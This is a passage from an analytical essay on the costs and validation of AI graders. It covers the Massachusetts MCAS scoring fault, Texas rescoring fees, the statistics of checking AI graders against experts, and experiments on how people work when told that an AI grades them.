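In Massachusetts, a fault in AI scoring affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the 2025 state tests, known as MCAS, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. In mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the students' essays. Two scores were off by one or two points. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, but the district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, thought it deserved a 6.

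The teacher told the principal and district leaders about the problem, and the state education department learned of it during the annual period when districts can check preliminary results. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state also rechecked the spread of scores in random batches of other essays. The state said the problem was resolved by early August, before students and families usually receive their full reports.

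The department described this as an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but its own total of 1,400 essays works out to nearly 10 per district.

In grades 3 to 8, people were already scoring 10% of essays alongside the engine, according to the Massachusetts education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. If the fault was spread evenly over those grades, they would have read about 140 of the affected essays, yet it was a teacher who reported the problem. Unlike a teacher, a hired scorer doesn't know the student and so has no reason to find a zero surprising.

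The fault also shows an advantage of automated scoring. Once the contractor understood the problem, it could look for every affected essay in the state. If dozens of human scorers had made 1,400 separate mistakes, the contractor would have had no common cause to trace.

### Why a low error rate can still be expensive

In Massachusetts, one known fault affected 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%. In Texas, grades had changed on 6,200 reading tests by late July 2025, about 0.2% of those taken. Neither figure is the share of all grades that were wrong, because the first covers only that one fault and the second depends on how many tests districts could afford to send back.

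Whether 0.19% is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does and how much the state saves. Nobody has reported what AI scoring saves Massachusetts, but if it saved 62 cents per essay, the average saving per answer in Texas, the state would save $465,000 on 750,000 essays. That is about $332 for each of the 1,400 wrong grades. If the average wrong grade did more than $332 of harm, the harm from this one fault would exceed the savings.

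The true saving is probably higher, because an essay takes longer to score than a short answer. The state probably reduced the harm by correcting the grades before the final reports. But a state could not tell from the error rate alone whether the saving outweighed the harm.

The average also leaves out who is harmed and who saves money. If each wrong grade did $100 of harm, the total would be $140,000, well below the $465,000 saved, but the harm would fall on 1,400 students and the saving would go to the state budget. Taxpayers share that saving, and it could help schools. Sarah Walker, who teaches English in Austin, dislikes the engine but told The Austin Chronicle that she would probably rather see the money spent on classrooms than on scorers.

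The district submitted 59 tests from Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas for rescoring, and 22 scores rose, seven of them from a fail to a pass. Some of those students no longer had to take remedial English. One could stay in a basketball class, and another had room for an advanced course. The new scores came weeks after the school year ended, so the seven who had passed had already spent part of the summer believing they had failed.

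Districts also have to pay to find the errors. By late July 2025, the scores on about 15,400 of the resubmitted tests in Texas had not changed. At $50 for each of these tests, the fees would come to about $770,000, or nearly 8% of the saving the agency reported for 2024. That is about $124 in fees for every test whose score did change, not counting the staff time spent choosing tests and filing requests.

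The fee also affects who gets a correction. Ben Jones, the principal at Thomas Jefferson, said parents there were unlikely to risk $50 because most families have low incomes. His students depended on the district to take that risk. A student with the same essay and the same wrong score would keep that score in a district that didn't submit any tests.

Texas may take on more of this cost. In September 2025 the commissioner said the state would automatically rescore some writing when one more point would change a student's overall result, according to Citizen Portal's *TEA commissioner defends A–F ratings, explains STAAR equating and standard‑setting to board* (2025), an AI-written summary of a state board meeting. That would give borderline students a second reading without a fee. It would do less for a student whose essay was wrongly given a zero, because that student may be several points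 below the next level.

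## What it takes to check an AI grader, and why experts are needed

Measuring an AI grader's accuracy takes people who can tell a right grade from a wrong one, and these are often the people the institution hoped to stop paying. This casts doubt on the fifth premise in the case for replacement, that checking the AI grader costs little.

A full validation goes in this order:

1. Experts write the rubric.
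2. At least two experts grade a sample of work, without seeing the AI's grades.
3. An analyst measures how closely the AI agrees with the experts, and how closely the experts agree with each other.
4. The analyst repeats the comparison for each group of people whose work the AI will grade.
5. Once the grader is in use, people keep checking random samples.
6. The institution validates again when the model, prompt, questions or population changes.

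### Writing the rubric

A language model can write its own rubric, but its grades may be less accurate as a result. Researchers at the University of Georgia had Mixtral write rubrics for middle school science questions and grade students' written answers with them. Its accuracy was 33.5% with its own rubrics and just over 50% with rubrics written by people.

Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. Its mistakes still show what a human rubric contributes. One question was about what happens to particles when heat reaches them. If a student mentioned a rise in temperature, Mixtral graded the answer as if the student knew the particles would move faster. A teacher would want to see that in the answer, and a rubric can require it. Giving the model graded examples without explanations made it rely even more on such shortcuts.

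The experts also have to choose a scale, and a finer one can make grades look more precise without making them more informative. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. When checked against human scores, GPT-4's scores distinguished only three levels of quality (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10). The paper's own AI grader therefore used a scale of 0, 1 and 2.

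### Why one expert isn't enough

If an AI grader disagrees with a single expert, nobody can tell which of them is wrong. Having a second expert grade the same work shows how often competent people disagree. Suppose each expert gives the right pass-or-fail verdict 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the work. Even a perfect AI grader would agree with each expert only 90% of the time, so an institution that demanded 95% agreement would reject it.

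Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-Fair*, needed an AI grader to score other models' answers to Chinese university exam questions on a scale of 0 to 3. To choose one, they ran two rounds of human evaluation and compared three candidate graders with the results. They chose GPT-4o, which agreed with the experts 90% of the time.

### How many pieces experts have to grade

The number depends on how precisely the institution wants to know the agreement rate. For an expected rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, a 95% confidence interval requires

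*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

To estimate 85% agreement to within 2 percentage points, experts have to grade 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.02², or about 1,225 pieces. At ten minutes each, that takes about 204 hours.

Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, cite a top rate of $500 an hour for oncologists who label text. At that rate, one expert's 1,225 grades cost about $102,000. The table also gives the cost at $40 an hour, the rate for the graduate students in the caption experiment:

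| Margin of error | Pieces to grade | Cost at $500 an hour | Cost at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 49 | $4,100 | $330 |
| ±5 points | 196 | $16,300 | $1,300 |
| ±2 points | 1,225 | $102,000 | $8,200 |
| ±1 point | 4,899 | $408,000 | $32,700 |

A second expert doubles these costs, unless the second expert grades only part of the sample.

The hourly rate matters less than it appears to in the table, because a high rate also makes the human grading that AI would replace more expensive. The share of the job that experts would still have to grade is a more useful figure. When the sample is a large part of a job with *N* pieces, the formula overstates the number needed, and the corrected number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*). For a margin of 2 points, experts would have to grade about 1,210 pieces out of 100,000 (1.2%), 1,091 out of 10,000 (11%), or 355 out of 500 (71%).

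A lecturer with 30 scripts would have to mark 29 of them to check an AI grader. With so few scripts, the lecturer can either grade by hand or trust a validation that somebody else did on different work.

### Checking each group separately

An AI grader can have a good overall rate and still grade a small group poorly. If a tenth of the students are still learning English, a sample of 1,225 contains only about 122 of their answers, and the margin of error for that group is more than 6 points. Measuring five groups to within 2 points each could take 6,125 expert grades.

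Agreement alone doesn't show whether the AI's errors favour a group or work against it, so the analyst should also compare the average AI and expert grades in each group.

### What a clean check shows

Even a long run of checks that finds no faults can miss a rare one. If a fraction *f* of grades is faulty, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no faults in 1,500 checks therefore shows only that the fault rate is probably below 0.2%.

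The fault affected 0.19% of the Massachusetts essays. A random check of 1,500 essays would have included about three affected ones on average, but about 6% of such checks would have included none.

The rule is also of little use for faults that affect only one question. If people check 1,500 answers spread evenly across a 100-question test, they see only 15 answers to each question. Even if they find nothing wrong with those 15, the fault rate on that question could be as high as about 18%. Every new question is therefore worth checking separately, even if the grader has a good record on the others.

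Checking the answers that look most suspicious will usually find more faults than checking a random sample, but it can't show how common faults are in the rest. Texas does both. With either method, the checker has to be able to recognise a fault.

### When the checking has to start again

If only the model or the prompt changes, the institution can test the new grader on work that experts have already graded, which costs little more than the model's fees. But this work becomes a weaker test each time someone uses it to improve the prompt, so the institution should set some of it aside for a final check.

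An institution needs new expert grades when the questions or the students change. Suppose an AI grader passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If it passes 70% of a batch, the true share of good answers is (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 62%. But if the next group of students writes more plausible bad answers, and the grader passes 40% of them, then only 55% of the answers are good at the same 70% pass rate. An institution that kept using the old correction would overstate the share of good answers by 7 points.

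*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two pass rates into its estimates, and notes that most evaluations either treat the AI's verdicts as correct or make rough corrections. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a correction may work better for some AI models' answers than for others. The German-law grader is an extreme case, since it passed its test on human-written answers but failed on AI-written ones.

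Changing the grading model can also shift the scores. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that scores given to single answers are likely to shift more than verdicts on which of two answers is better. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask how long a specially trained AI grader stays useful as new models and questions appear.

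The experts may change too. *HERO* (2026) explains that if reliable graders do more of the grading in one round than in another, a difference between the rounds may reflect the graders instead of the work they graded. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on executives' decisions, found expert evaluation the best method for such open-ended tasks. But repeating the evaluation for newer models gets harder as the organisation loses access to the original experts. An institution that has laid off its own graders will face this problem sooner.

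### Choosing which pieces experts grade

Metric Match is a method for getting more out of a small number of expert grades. It works as follows:

1. The AI grader under test and several other models grade all the work.
2. A program calculates how closely the grader agrees with the other models across the whole set.
3. The program draws 20 random samples of the size that the experts can afford to grade, and makes the same calculation for each.
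4. The experts grade the sample whose result is closest to the result for the whole set.

The method assumes that a sample typical of how the models agree with each other will also be typical of how the grader agrees with people. Unell and colleagues tested it with five models on 15 sets of human scores. It reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% and the number of expert grades needed by 32.5%, compared with choosing one sample at random. In a medical example, expert grades on 25 items chosen this way gave the same precision as grades on 50 items chosen at random. At five minutes per grade and $500 an hour, this saved $1,041.67.

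An institution that validates a grader once can expect less than these averages suggest. In single trials, Metric Match beat a random sample only 53.8% of the time. Its advantage also shrank as the samples grew to the maximum of 50 pieces, so the results don't show that it would help much with a sample of 1,225. Unell and colleagues also warn against confusing the agreement they estimate with accuracy.

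### Correcting many AI grades with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of expert grades with a large set of AI grades. Suppose an AI grader marks 80% of 10,000 answers correct. Experts then grade 200 of those answers, chosen at random. The AI marked 81% of the 200 correct, while the experts marked 74% correct. Subtracting this 7-point difference from the AI's 80% gives an estimate of 73% for all 10,000 answers.

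The correction removes the AI's bias from the average, but it doesn't correct any individual grade. How much expert work it saves depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the experts'. With the best weighting and a very large number of AI grades,

expert grades needed = number needed without AI × (1 − *ρ*²)

A correlation of 0.9 between AI and expert grades would save 81% of the expert grades, but a correlation of 0.5 would save only 25%. *The RAT* (2026) gives an example of a weak AI grader, GPT-4o mini, which passed many wrong answers on a question-answering test. The researchers tried adding its labels to 200 human-labelled samples from the test, and concluded that large volumes of such labels can't replace even modest amounts of human labelling.

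### Why a second AI can at best halve the expert work

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) found in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the required number of expert labels by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were even smaller.

The reason is easiest to see with right-or-wrong answers. Suppose a model's answers are right with probability *p*, which is at least one half. A judge that approved every answer would also be right with probability *p*, yet its verdicts would contain no information. Among judges that are right more often than not, but no more often than *p*, the most useful one makes all its mistakes by rejecting right answers. For that judge, *ρ*² = 1 − 1/(2*p*), and the formula becomes

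expert grades needed = number needed without AI × 1/(2*p*)

As *p* approaches 1, the number needed approaches half. At lower values of *p*, the saving is smaller.

The same calculation applies when an institution uses a second AI to check its AI grader. If the grader is right 85% of the time and the second AI's verdicts on its grades are no more accurate, the number of expert grades needed falls from 1,225 to 721 at best. At the oncologists' rate, that would cut the cost from about $102,000 to about $60,000.

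This derivation assumes that every grade is either right or wrong, that the experts grade a random sample and, most importantly, that the judge is no more accurate than what it judges. A strong model that marks schoolwork against a worked solution may well be more accurate than the students. And if the second AI judged 95% of the first one's grades correctly, the institution might need only 360 expert grades.

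But the institution has to know that the second AI is that accurate, and it needs expert grades to find out. The limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge, the case that concerned Dorner and colleagues.

### Tests for replacing a human grader

Even a precise agreement rate doesn't show whether an AI grader is good enough to replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that answers this question yes or no. At least three people grade the same 50 to 100 pieces. The test then leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person's grades and the AI's with those of the remaining people.

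For each piece, the AI scores a point if it is at least as close to the others as the person is. The person scores a point if the reverse is true, so both score when they tie. The AI beats the person if

AI's share of points > person's share of points − *ε*

and the result is statistically significant. The AI passes if it beats at least half the people. The allowance *ε* reflects the lower cost and effort of AI grading. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

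The allowance lets an AI grader pass even if it is worse than the people it would replace. Suppose the AI scores a point on 70% of pieces and each expert on 80%. The AI can pass if the sample is large enough, because 0.70 is more than 0.80 − 0.20. With the same figures, it would fail against crowdworkers. An institution that uses this allowance and also counts the full saving in wages counts the AI's low cost twice.

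Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within tasks. When assessing images of skin lesions, all the models passed on colour features but struggled with shape features. A model could therefore pass overall even though part of the work still needs a doctor.

If three experts each graded 100 pieces, at ten minutes per piece and $500 an hour, the test would cost $25,000. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a version that doesn't need the same people to grade every piece. It replaces one human grade in each panel with the AI's and tests whether the panel's agreement falls. About 100 pieces are often enough, and models passed in about half of the situations tested.

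Both tests measure how well the AI reproduces what human graders have in common, including any mistakes they share.

### Why a layperson can't stand in for an expert

At $20 an hour, a layperson could provide the 1,225 reference grades for about $4,100 instead of $102,000. But the layperson's grades might lead the institution to choose the wrong AI grader.

Suppose the layperson judges answers correctly 70% of the time. An AI grader that is right 85% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the layperson's, will agree with the layperson on 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 64% of the answers. Another AI grader is right only 70% of the time but makes its mistakes on the same answers as the layperson, so the two will agree on every answer. The check would favour the worse grader, and a larger sample would make the institution more confident in the wrong choice.

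Mixtral gave credit for the right keywords in science answers, and a checker who doesn't know the science may do the same. A language model can also give a fluent reason for a wrong grade, and a layperson has no independent way to assess that reason.

The right expert depends on what the grade is supposed to measure. If a caption is meant to interest ordinary readers, they are the experts on whether it does. Laypeople can also check whether the software has skipped a page or added up the marks wrongly. They can't replace an expert when the right grade depends on knowledge that neither the work nor the rubric supplies.

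### When experts disagree about the right answer

Some work is so hard to judge that even experts need help to produce usable reference grades. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

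Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched other researchers' 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Among preferences that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion, agreement was 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that another researcher would agree on these 92 pairs 77% of the time.

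The recorded discussions show why expertise mattered. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, and a careful layperson could have pointed that out. But in 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 23%, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work.

The researchers spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes discussing each set of five prompts, with three proposals per prompt. With four researchers on each of the 45 prompts, that comes to 90 hours, or nearly an hour of expert time for each of the 92 pairs in the final test. Even so, 92 pairs are only enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about 10 points.

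The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and there were too few pairs to distinguish any of their results from guessing. Some models' estimates of a proposal's chance of winning also shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers reversed the order of the two proposals.

One reader of *TASTE* objected on the discussion site LessWrong that neither the experts nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The experts had about ten minutes per proposal, and the models had few tokens and no web search. This is a reasonable objection to treating the result as the limit of what models can do. But giving the experts an hour per proposal would increase the time needed for the reference grades about sixfold, to some 540 hours for the same 92 pairs.

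## How an AI grader changes people's effort and the quality of their work

The sixth premise in the case for replacement is that people do the same work whoever grades it. This premise can be false for two reasons. People may learn more or less from an AI grader's feedback than from a person's. They may also work differently just because they know an AI is grading them, which researchers call the disclosure effect.

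### 208 caption writers

The caption experiment isolated the effect of telling people that an AI would grade their work. In November 2024, Almog and colleagues recruited 208 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. The researchers told a random 105 that ChatGPT would grade their captions and the other 103 that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other, and a reminder of who the grader was stayed on the screen while they wrote.

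Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image among captions with the same kind of grader. Both groups therefore won the same share of bonuses, so expecting a lenient grader gave nobody a reason to slack off. The captions could be ranked only after people had finished writing, so while they worked, the groups differed only in what they knew about the grader.

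Afterwards, GPT-4o and three graduate students graded every caption, whichever group it came from:

| Average per caption | Told that a person would grade | Told that ChatGPT would grade |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time spent | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Graduate students' grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |
| GPT-4o's grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |

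People writing for ChatGPT produced longer captions in less time. It is less clear whether the captions were worse. GPT-4o gave lower grades to the people writing for it, even though they could have tailored their captions to a chatbot. The graduate students gave those people slightly higher grades overall, but only two of the three students graded them higher.

### Why the quality loss depends on caption length

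Almog and colleagues explain the conflict by comparing captions of equal length. At equal length, both kinds of grader rated the captions written for ChatGPT lower, by 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on the grader and the prompt.

The raw difference and the equal-length difference are related as follows:

raw difference = difference at equal length + grade points per character × difference in length

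An extra 100 characters raised the grade students gave a caption by about 1 point and the grade GPT-4o gave by about 0.5. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, which added about 0.22 points to the students' grades and 0.11 to GPT-4o's. Subtracting these amounts changes the difference between the groups from +0.10 to −0.12 in the students' grades and from −0.27 to −0.38 in GPT-4o's, so after adjusting for length, the students also graded the captions written for ChatGPT lower.

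Comparing captions of equal length can mislead, because the choice of grader also changed how much people wrote. Suppose half the writers are careful, always write 250 characters and always get a 6. The other half are casual and always get a 4, but they write 200 characters when a person is grading and 250 when ChatGPT is. The average grade is 5 with either grader. Among 250-character captions, however, the average is 6 when a person is grading, because only the careful writers write that much, and 5 when ChatGPT is. An analyst who compared only those captions would report a one-point drop under ChatGPT, although no writer's grade had changed.

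The published figure may therefore partly reflect which people write captions of a given length. An employer considering replacing a human grader needs the comparison without the length control, because people will choose how long to make their captions. The captions would be about 10% longer, and their average grade would be 2% higher if the students' grades are right, or 4% lower if GPT-4o's are. This comparison also gives *w*, the value lost through worse work in the full-cost formula. On the students' grades, *w* would be about zero or slightly negative.

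The equal-length figure matters more to an employer who pays by the character or whose readers have little time. Even then, it doesn't predict what would happen if the employer fixed the length in advance, since people might put their effort into something else.

The raw differences are also less certain than they look. Almog and colleagues report p-values of 0.0046 for the students' grades and 0.0001 for GPT-4o's, but these tests appear to treat the 4,160 captions as independent. Each person wrote 20 of them, and someone who writes one good caption will probably write more. The researchers allowed for this in the equal-length comparison, where the drop remained statistically significant. The 0.10-point difference in the students' grades is so small that it might not be significant after the same adjustment.

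### Who pasted text

The researchers couldn't directly observe whether participants used outside tools, so they treated pasted text as the main sign that they had. The share of captions with pasted text was nearly twice as high when ChatGPT was grading as when a human was, a difference of 9.7 percentage points.

Pasting accounts for most of the time saved. A typed caption took nearly three times as long as a pasted one, so the extra pasting alone would have cut the average from 94 seconds to about 88. Pasting doesn't explain the extra length, because people writing for ChatGPT produced longer captions whether they pasted or typed.

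The graduate students preferred pasted captions, which explains why they gave the ChatGPT group higher grades overall. When the researchers compared the groups separately for pasted and typed captions, the students' grades no longer differed significantly, but GPT-4o still gave lower grades to the people writing for it. These comparisons have the same weakness as the length control, because the choice of grader also affected who pasted.

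The doubling depends on a small number of people. Twenty-six participants pasted text into 18 or more of their 20 captions, and they produced at least 468 of the roughly 640 captions with pasted text. The ChatGPT group had about 200 more pasted captions than it would have had at the other group's rate, and 10 or 11 habitual pasters could account for the difference. Random assignment might have put a few more of them in one group.

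A plausible reason for the increase, however, is that an AI grader may remove any embarrassment people feel about using AI in front of a person. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. They followed the recommendations less often when an evaluator could see how much they relied on them, and did the job less well as a result.

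Whether captions pasted from a chatbot are a problem depends on what the employer needs them for. A shop may be happy to use them on its website, since human graders liked them better. But a company that needs human descriptions to test its software would be paying for text that a chatbot may have written.

Almog and colleagues suggest that people took more care for a human grader because a person's approval is rewarding in itself. Participants rated how happy a high score would make them, apart from the money, at 4.41 out of 5 for a human grader and 4.09 for ChatGPT. But the researchers also suggest that people may have expected a human grader to prefer concise captions. In that case, some of the difference would come from guesses about how each grader would score captions, and a clearer rubric might reduce it.

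### 1,491 food-bank volunteers

The caption writers could earn more than twice their basic fee by doing well. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, studied people who had less to gain. They recruited 2,280 Americans for a paid survey and asked them whether they would also spend a few minutes helping a good cause. The 1,491 who agreed watched a short video about hunger and wrote a message asking people to donate to a local food bank.

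The researchers told each volunteer, at random, that either a group of people or an AI would judge their messages. The AI was GPT-4. Some volunteers could also earn a bonus of one cent for each point out of 100, and $10 more if their message was among the 20 best. To measure effort, the researchers used software to time everyone's writing. They didn't tell the volunteers about the timing, so nobody was trying to improve this measure.

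Across all the volunteers, those with an AI grader wrote for 23 seconds less than those with human graders when there was a bonus, and 7 seconds less when there wasn't. Neither reduction was clearly different from zero. Those with human graders and no bonus wrote for 294 seconds on average.

The results were clearer when Abel and colleagues divided the volunteers by their commitment to the cause, as they had planned before the experiment. Everyone had rated from 0 to 100 how much priority the government should give to food shortages over other social problems. Volunteers below the median of 80 wrote for 36 seconds less without a bonus and 40 seconds less with one, a reduction of 12% to 14%. Those above the median showed no detectable change. Many in the lower group still cared about the cause, since all of them had volunteered and even a rating of 75 fell below the median.

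### Why a bonus and human-like criteria didn't help

The bonus made people work longer, by about 42 seconds with human graders and 26 with the AI. But it didn't close the gap between the two. Among less committed volunteers, the gap was about as large with a bonus as without one.

One explanation is that a bonus motivates people only if they expect the grader to recognise good work. Volunteers rated the AI's ability to identify the most effective messages about 1 point lower on a 10-point scale than people's. If a grader seems to award points almost at random, trying harder has little effect on the expected bonus. The equal number of bonuses in the caption experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, because people may think an AI will give those bonuses to the wrong captions.

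This explanation accounts for only part of the result. When Abel and colleagues adjusted for how effective each volunteer thought the grader was, the reduction in writing time for less committed volunteers without a bonus shrank from 41 seconds to 31, so about three-quarters of it remained. More committed volunteers had similar doubts about the AI but didn't write for less time. Doubt may reduce effort only when people don't have another strong reason to do the work.

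The researchers also truthfully told another group, which had no bonus, that the AI was "human-like" and would consider how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable each message was. People in this group believed the description, and they were about 20 percentage points more likely than volunteers with the ordinary AI grader to expect emotional language and anecdotes to earn a good score. But they didn't consider the AI any fairer or better at finding good messages.

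They didn't write for longer either. Without a bonus, average writing time was about 1 second longer with the ordinary AI than with human graders, and about 15 seconds shorter with the "human-like" one. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the description helped. Volunteers may have believed that the AI was looking for sympathy in their writing but doubted that it could recognise it.

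### How much worse the messages were

Shorter writing time matters to the food bank only if the messages raise less money. Abel and colleagues asked 1,000 other people to rate the messages' effectiveness from 0 to 100. Without a bonus, messages written for the AI scored about 2 points lower, though the evidence for this difference was weak. Among less committed volunteers, they scored 3.5 points lower. With a bonus, those volunteers spent 40 seconds less writing, but their messages were not measurably worse.

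Writing time is a poor guide to quality in this task. An extra 162 seconds of writing was associated with a rating only 0.08 standard deviations, or about 2 points, higher. At that rate, writing for 36 fewer seconds would lower a rating by about half a point. Most of the 3.5-point drop must have another cause, such as less careful thought while writing, or be partly due to chance.

The AI grader also seemed to reduce the effort people put into unpaid extra work. Less committed volunteers without a bonus spent 16% less time on an optional hashtag-writing task. An employer might not notice this loss, because such work usually isn't graded.

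Using AI to judge messages may also affect donations. Abel and colleagues asked the people who rated the messages whether they would give to an organisation that used AI to choose its fundraising messages. About 30% said they would be less likely to donate, 3% said more likely, and the rest said it would make no difference. When the volunteers could donate part of their bonus, those with an AI grader gave 4.5% to 6% less, but this difference could be due to chance.

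### A call centre that sometimes misnamed the grader

Neither the caption writers nor the volunteers received feedback during the main task. In an ordinary job, people can use feedback to improve, and an AI may give better feedback than a busy manager. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) measured this benefit and the disclosure effect separately.

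The experiment took place at a large financial company in Asia, before language-model graders existed. It involved 265 new employees who phoned people with overdue loans. Every day for a month, each employee received an email that highlighted mistakes in five of the previous day's calls and suggested better wording. Either an experienced manager or an AI system found the mistakes. The system transcribed the calls and compared the employee's words with examples of good practice.

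If the company had simply given some employees AI feedback and told them so, the researchers could not have separated the quality of the feedback from the employees' reaction to the label. They therefore randomised the two independently. About half the employees received an email that named the wrong source. These are the average amounts collected per employee per day, in local currency:

| Who produced the feedback | Email named a manager | Email named the AI |
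|---|---|---|
| Manager | 10,489 | 9,994 |
| AI | 11,882 | 11,212 |

Naming the AI as the source of the feedback reduced collections by 4.7% when a manager had produced the feedback and by 5.6% when the AI had. Each of these comparisons isolates the effect of disclosure because only the label changed. Compared with manager feedback under the same label, AI feedback raised collections by 13.3% when the email named a manager and by 12.2% when it named the AI. Combining the groups, Tong and colleagues report a gain of 12.9% from AI feedback and a loss of 5.4% from naming the AI.

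An honest employer can use only two of these four options, manager feedback labelled as the manager's or AI feedback labelled as AI. Switching from labelled manager feedback to labelled AI feedback raised collections by 6.9%, from 10,489 to 11,212, even though the AI label cancelled nearly half of what the AI feedback could have gained.

The AI feedback was more thorough. Its emails identified about 24 mistakes on average, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and offered more suggestions for each. But employees learned less from the AI's feedback when they knew where it came from. By the fourth week, they had stopped making 14 of the mistakes flagged in the first week, compared with about 18 for employees who thought a manager had written the AI's feedback. In a survey afterwards, employees whose emails named the AI trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to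 AI.

An employee's earlier collections, a few personal characteristics and the source of the feedback together explain 96% of the variation in collections. That is surprisingly high, given that collections depend on whether debtors pay. A confidentiality agreement prevents Tong and colleagues from publishing the full data, so outsiders can't examine why the fit is so close. It would be unwise to assume that another company would gain 6.9%.

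### When a person and an AI share the feedback

The call-centre emails named either a manager or an AI. Many employers will use both, so Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, tested labels that describe shared work. They showed 192 Hungarian employees the same piece of feedback from an imaginary manager and varied only the account of how the manager had produced it. Asked how the feedback would affect their motivation, with 4 as the midpoint of a 7-point scale, people gave these average answers:

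- 4.79 if the manager had written it alone
- 4.68 if the manager had written it and used AI to refine it
- 4.30 if AI had written it and the manager had reviewed it
- 3.66 if AI had written it and the manager had sent it unchanged

This suggests that keeping a person involved may reduce the disclosure effect, especially if that person writes the first draft. But having AI polish a manager's draft saves the manager little time. The third arrangement saves more, but its advantage over unreviewed AI feedback was not statistically significant for motivation.

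People may react more strongly to an imagined AI manager than to one they actually work under. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which online workers performed equally well under AI and human management and reported similar motivation. In a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

### Lower pay from an AI manager in Minecraft

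In an experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), an AI manager paid people less and they seemed not to mind. The 382 workers were players of Minecraft, a building game, and had three 10-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe, which takes several steps. After each round, a manager rated them beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

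Skilled players managed some of the workers, and an AI managed others using fixed rules about how far a worker had progressed. Neither of the study's two AIs was a language model. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round, and the rule-based AI paid 18, about 40% less. Yet the workers under this AI did not rate their treatment as less fair, and the researchers detected no loss of motivation.

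Pay fell, whether or not anyone intended it, because the AI rarely gave the top rating, which carried a bonus. It rated 88% of performances as intermediate and 1% as advanced, while human managers rated 46% as advanced. Essay markers find that language models bunch scores in the middle of the scale in the same way.

The cut also reduced total pay by only about 4%. Workers received $7.80 for taking part, whatever their ratings. Over three rounds, the average bonus fell from 87 cents to 54. People who accept such a small loss in a 40-minute game might object to losing 40% of their wages.

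The researchers measured motivation by asking people about enjoyment, effort, pressure and choice, so the finding is about how people said they felt. It is also less definite than the paper's title. The estimated change in motivation under the rule-based AI was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.05. A second AI, which had learned from people's ratings of recorded games, cut the bonus by 60%. The change under that AI was −0.14, which the researchers did count as a loss. The first interval includes −0.14, so the experiment doesn't show that the two AIs affected motivation differently.

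Dong and colleagues think people react less strongly to a low rating from an AI because they don't take it as a personal insult. Under human managers, workers who received a lower rating than they expected felt unfairly treated. That link was weaker when the rule-based AI gave the ratings, but it returned when a human manager gave them with the same AI's advice. The researchers see the weaker reaction as a danger because complaints help stop employers from underpaying people. A firm might record lower bonuses as a saving, even though they are a loss to its workers.

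### Why the experiments disagree

The four experiments tested different combinations of work, pay and feedback:

| Experiment | Work | Time under the grader | What the grade affected | Feedback before the work ended | Main result of using or naming an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almog and colleagues | Image captions | 75 minutes | Up to $20 in bonuses | None | Longer captions, more pasting, mixed grades |
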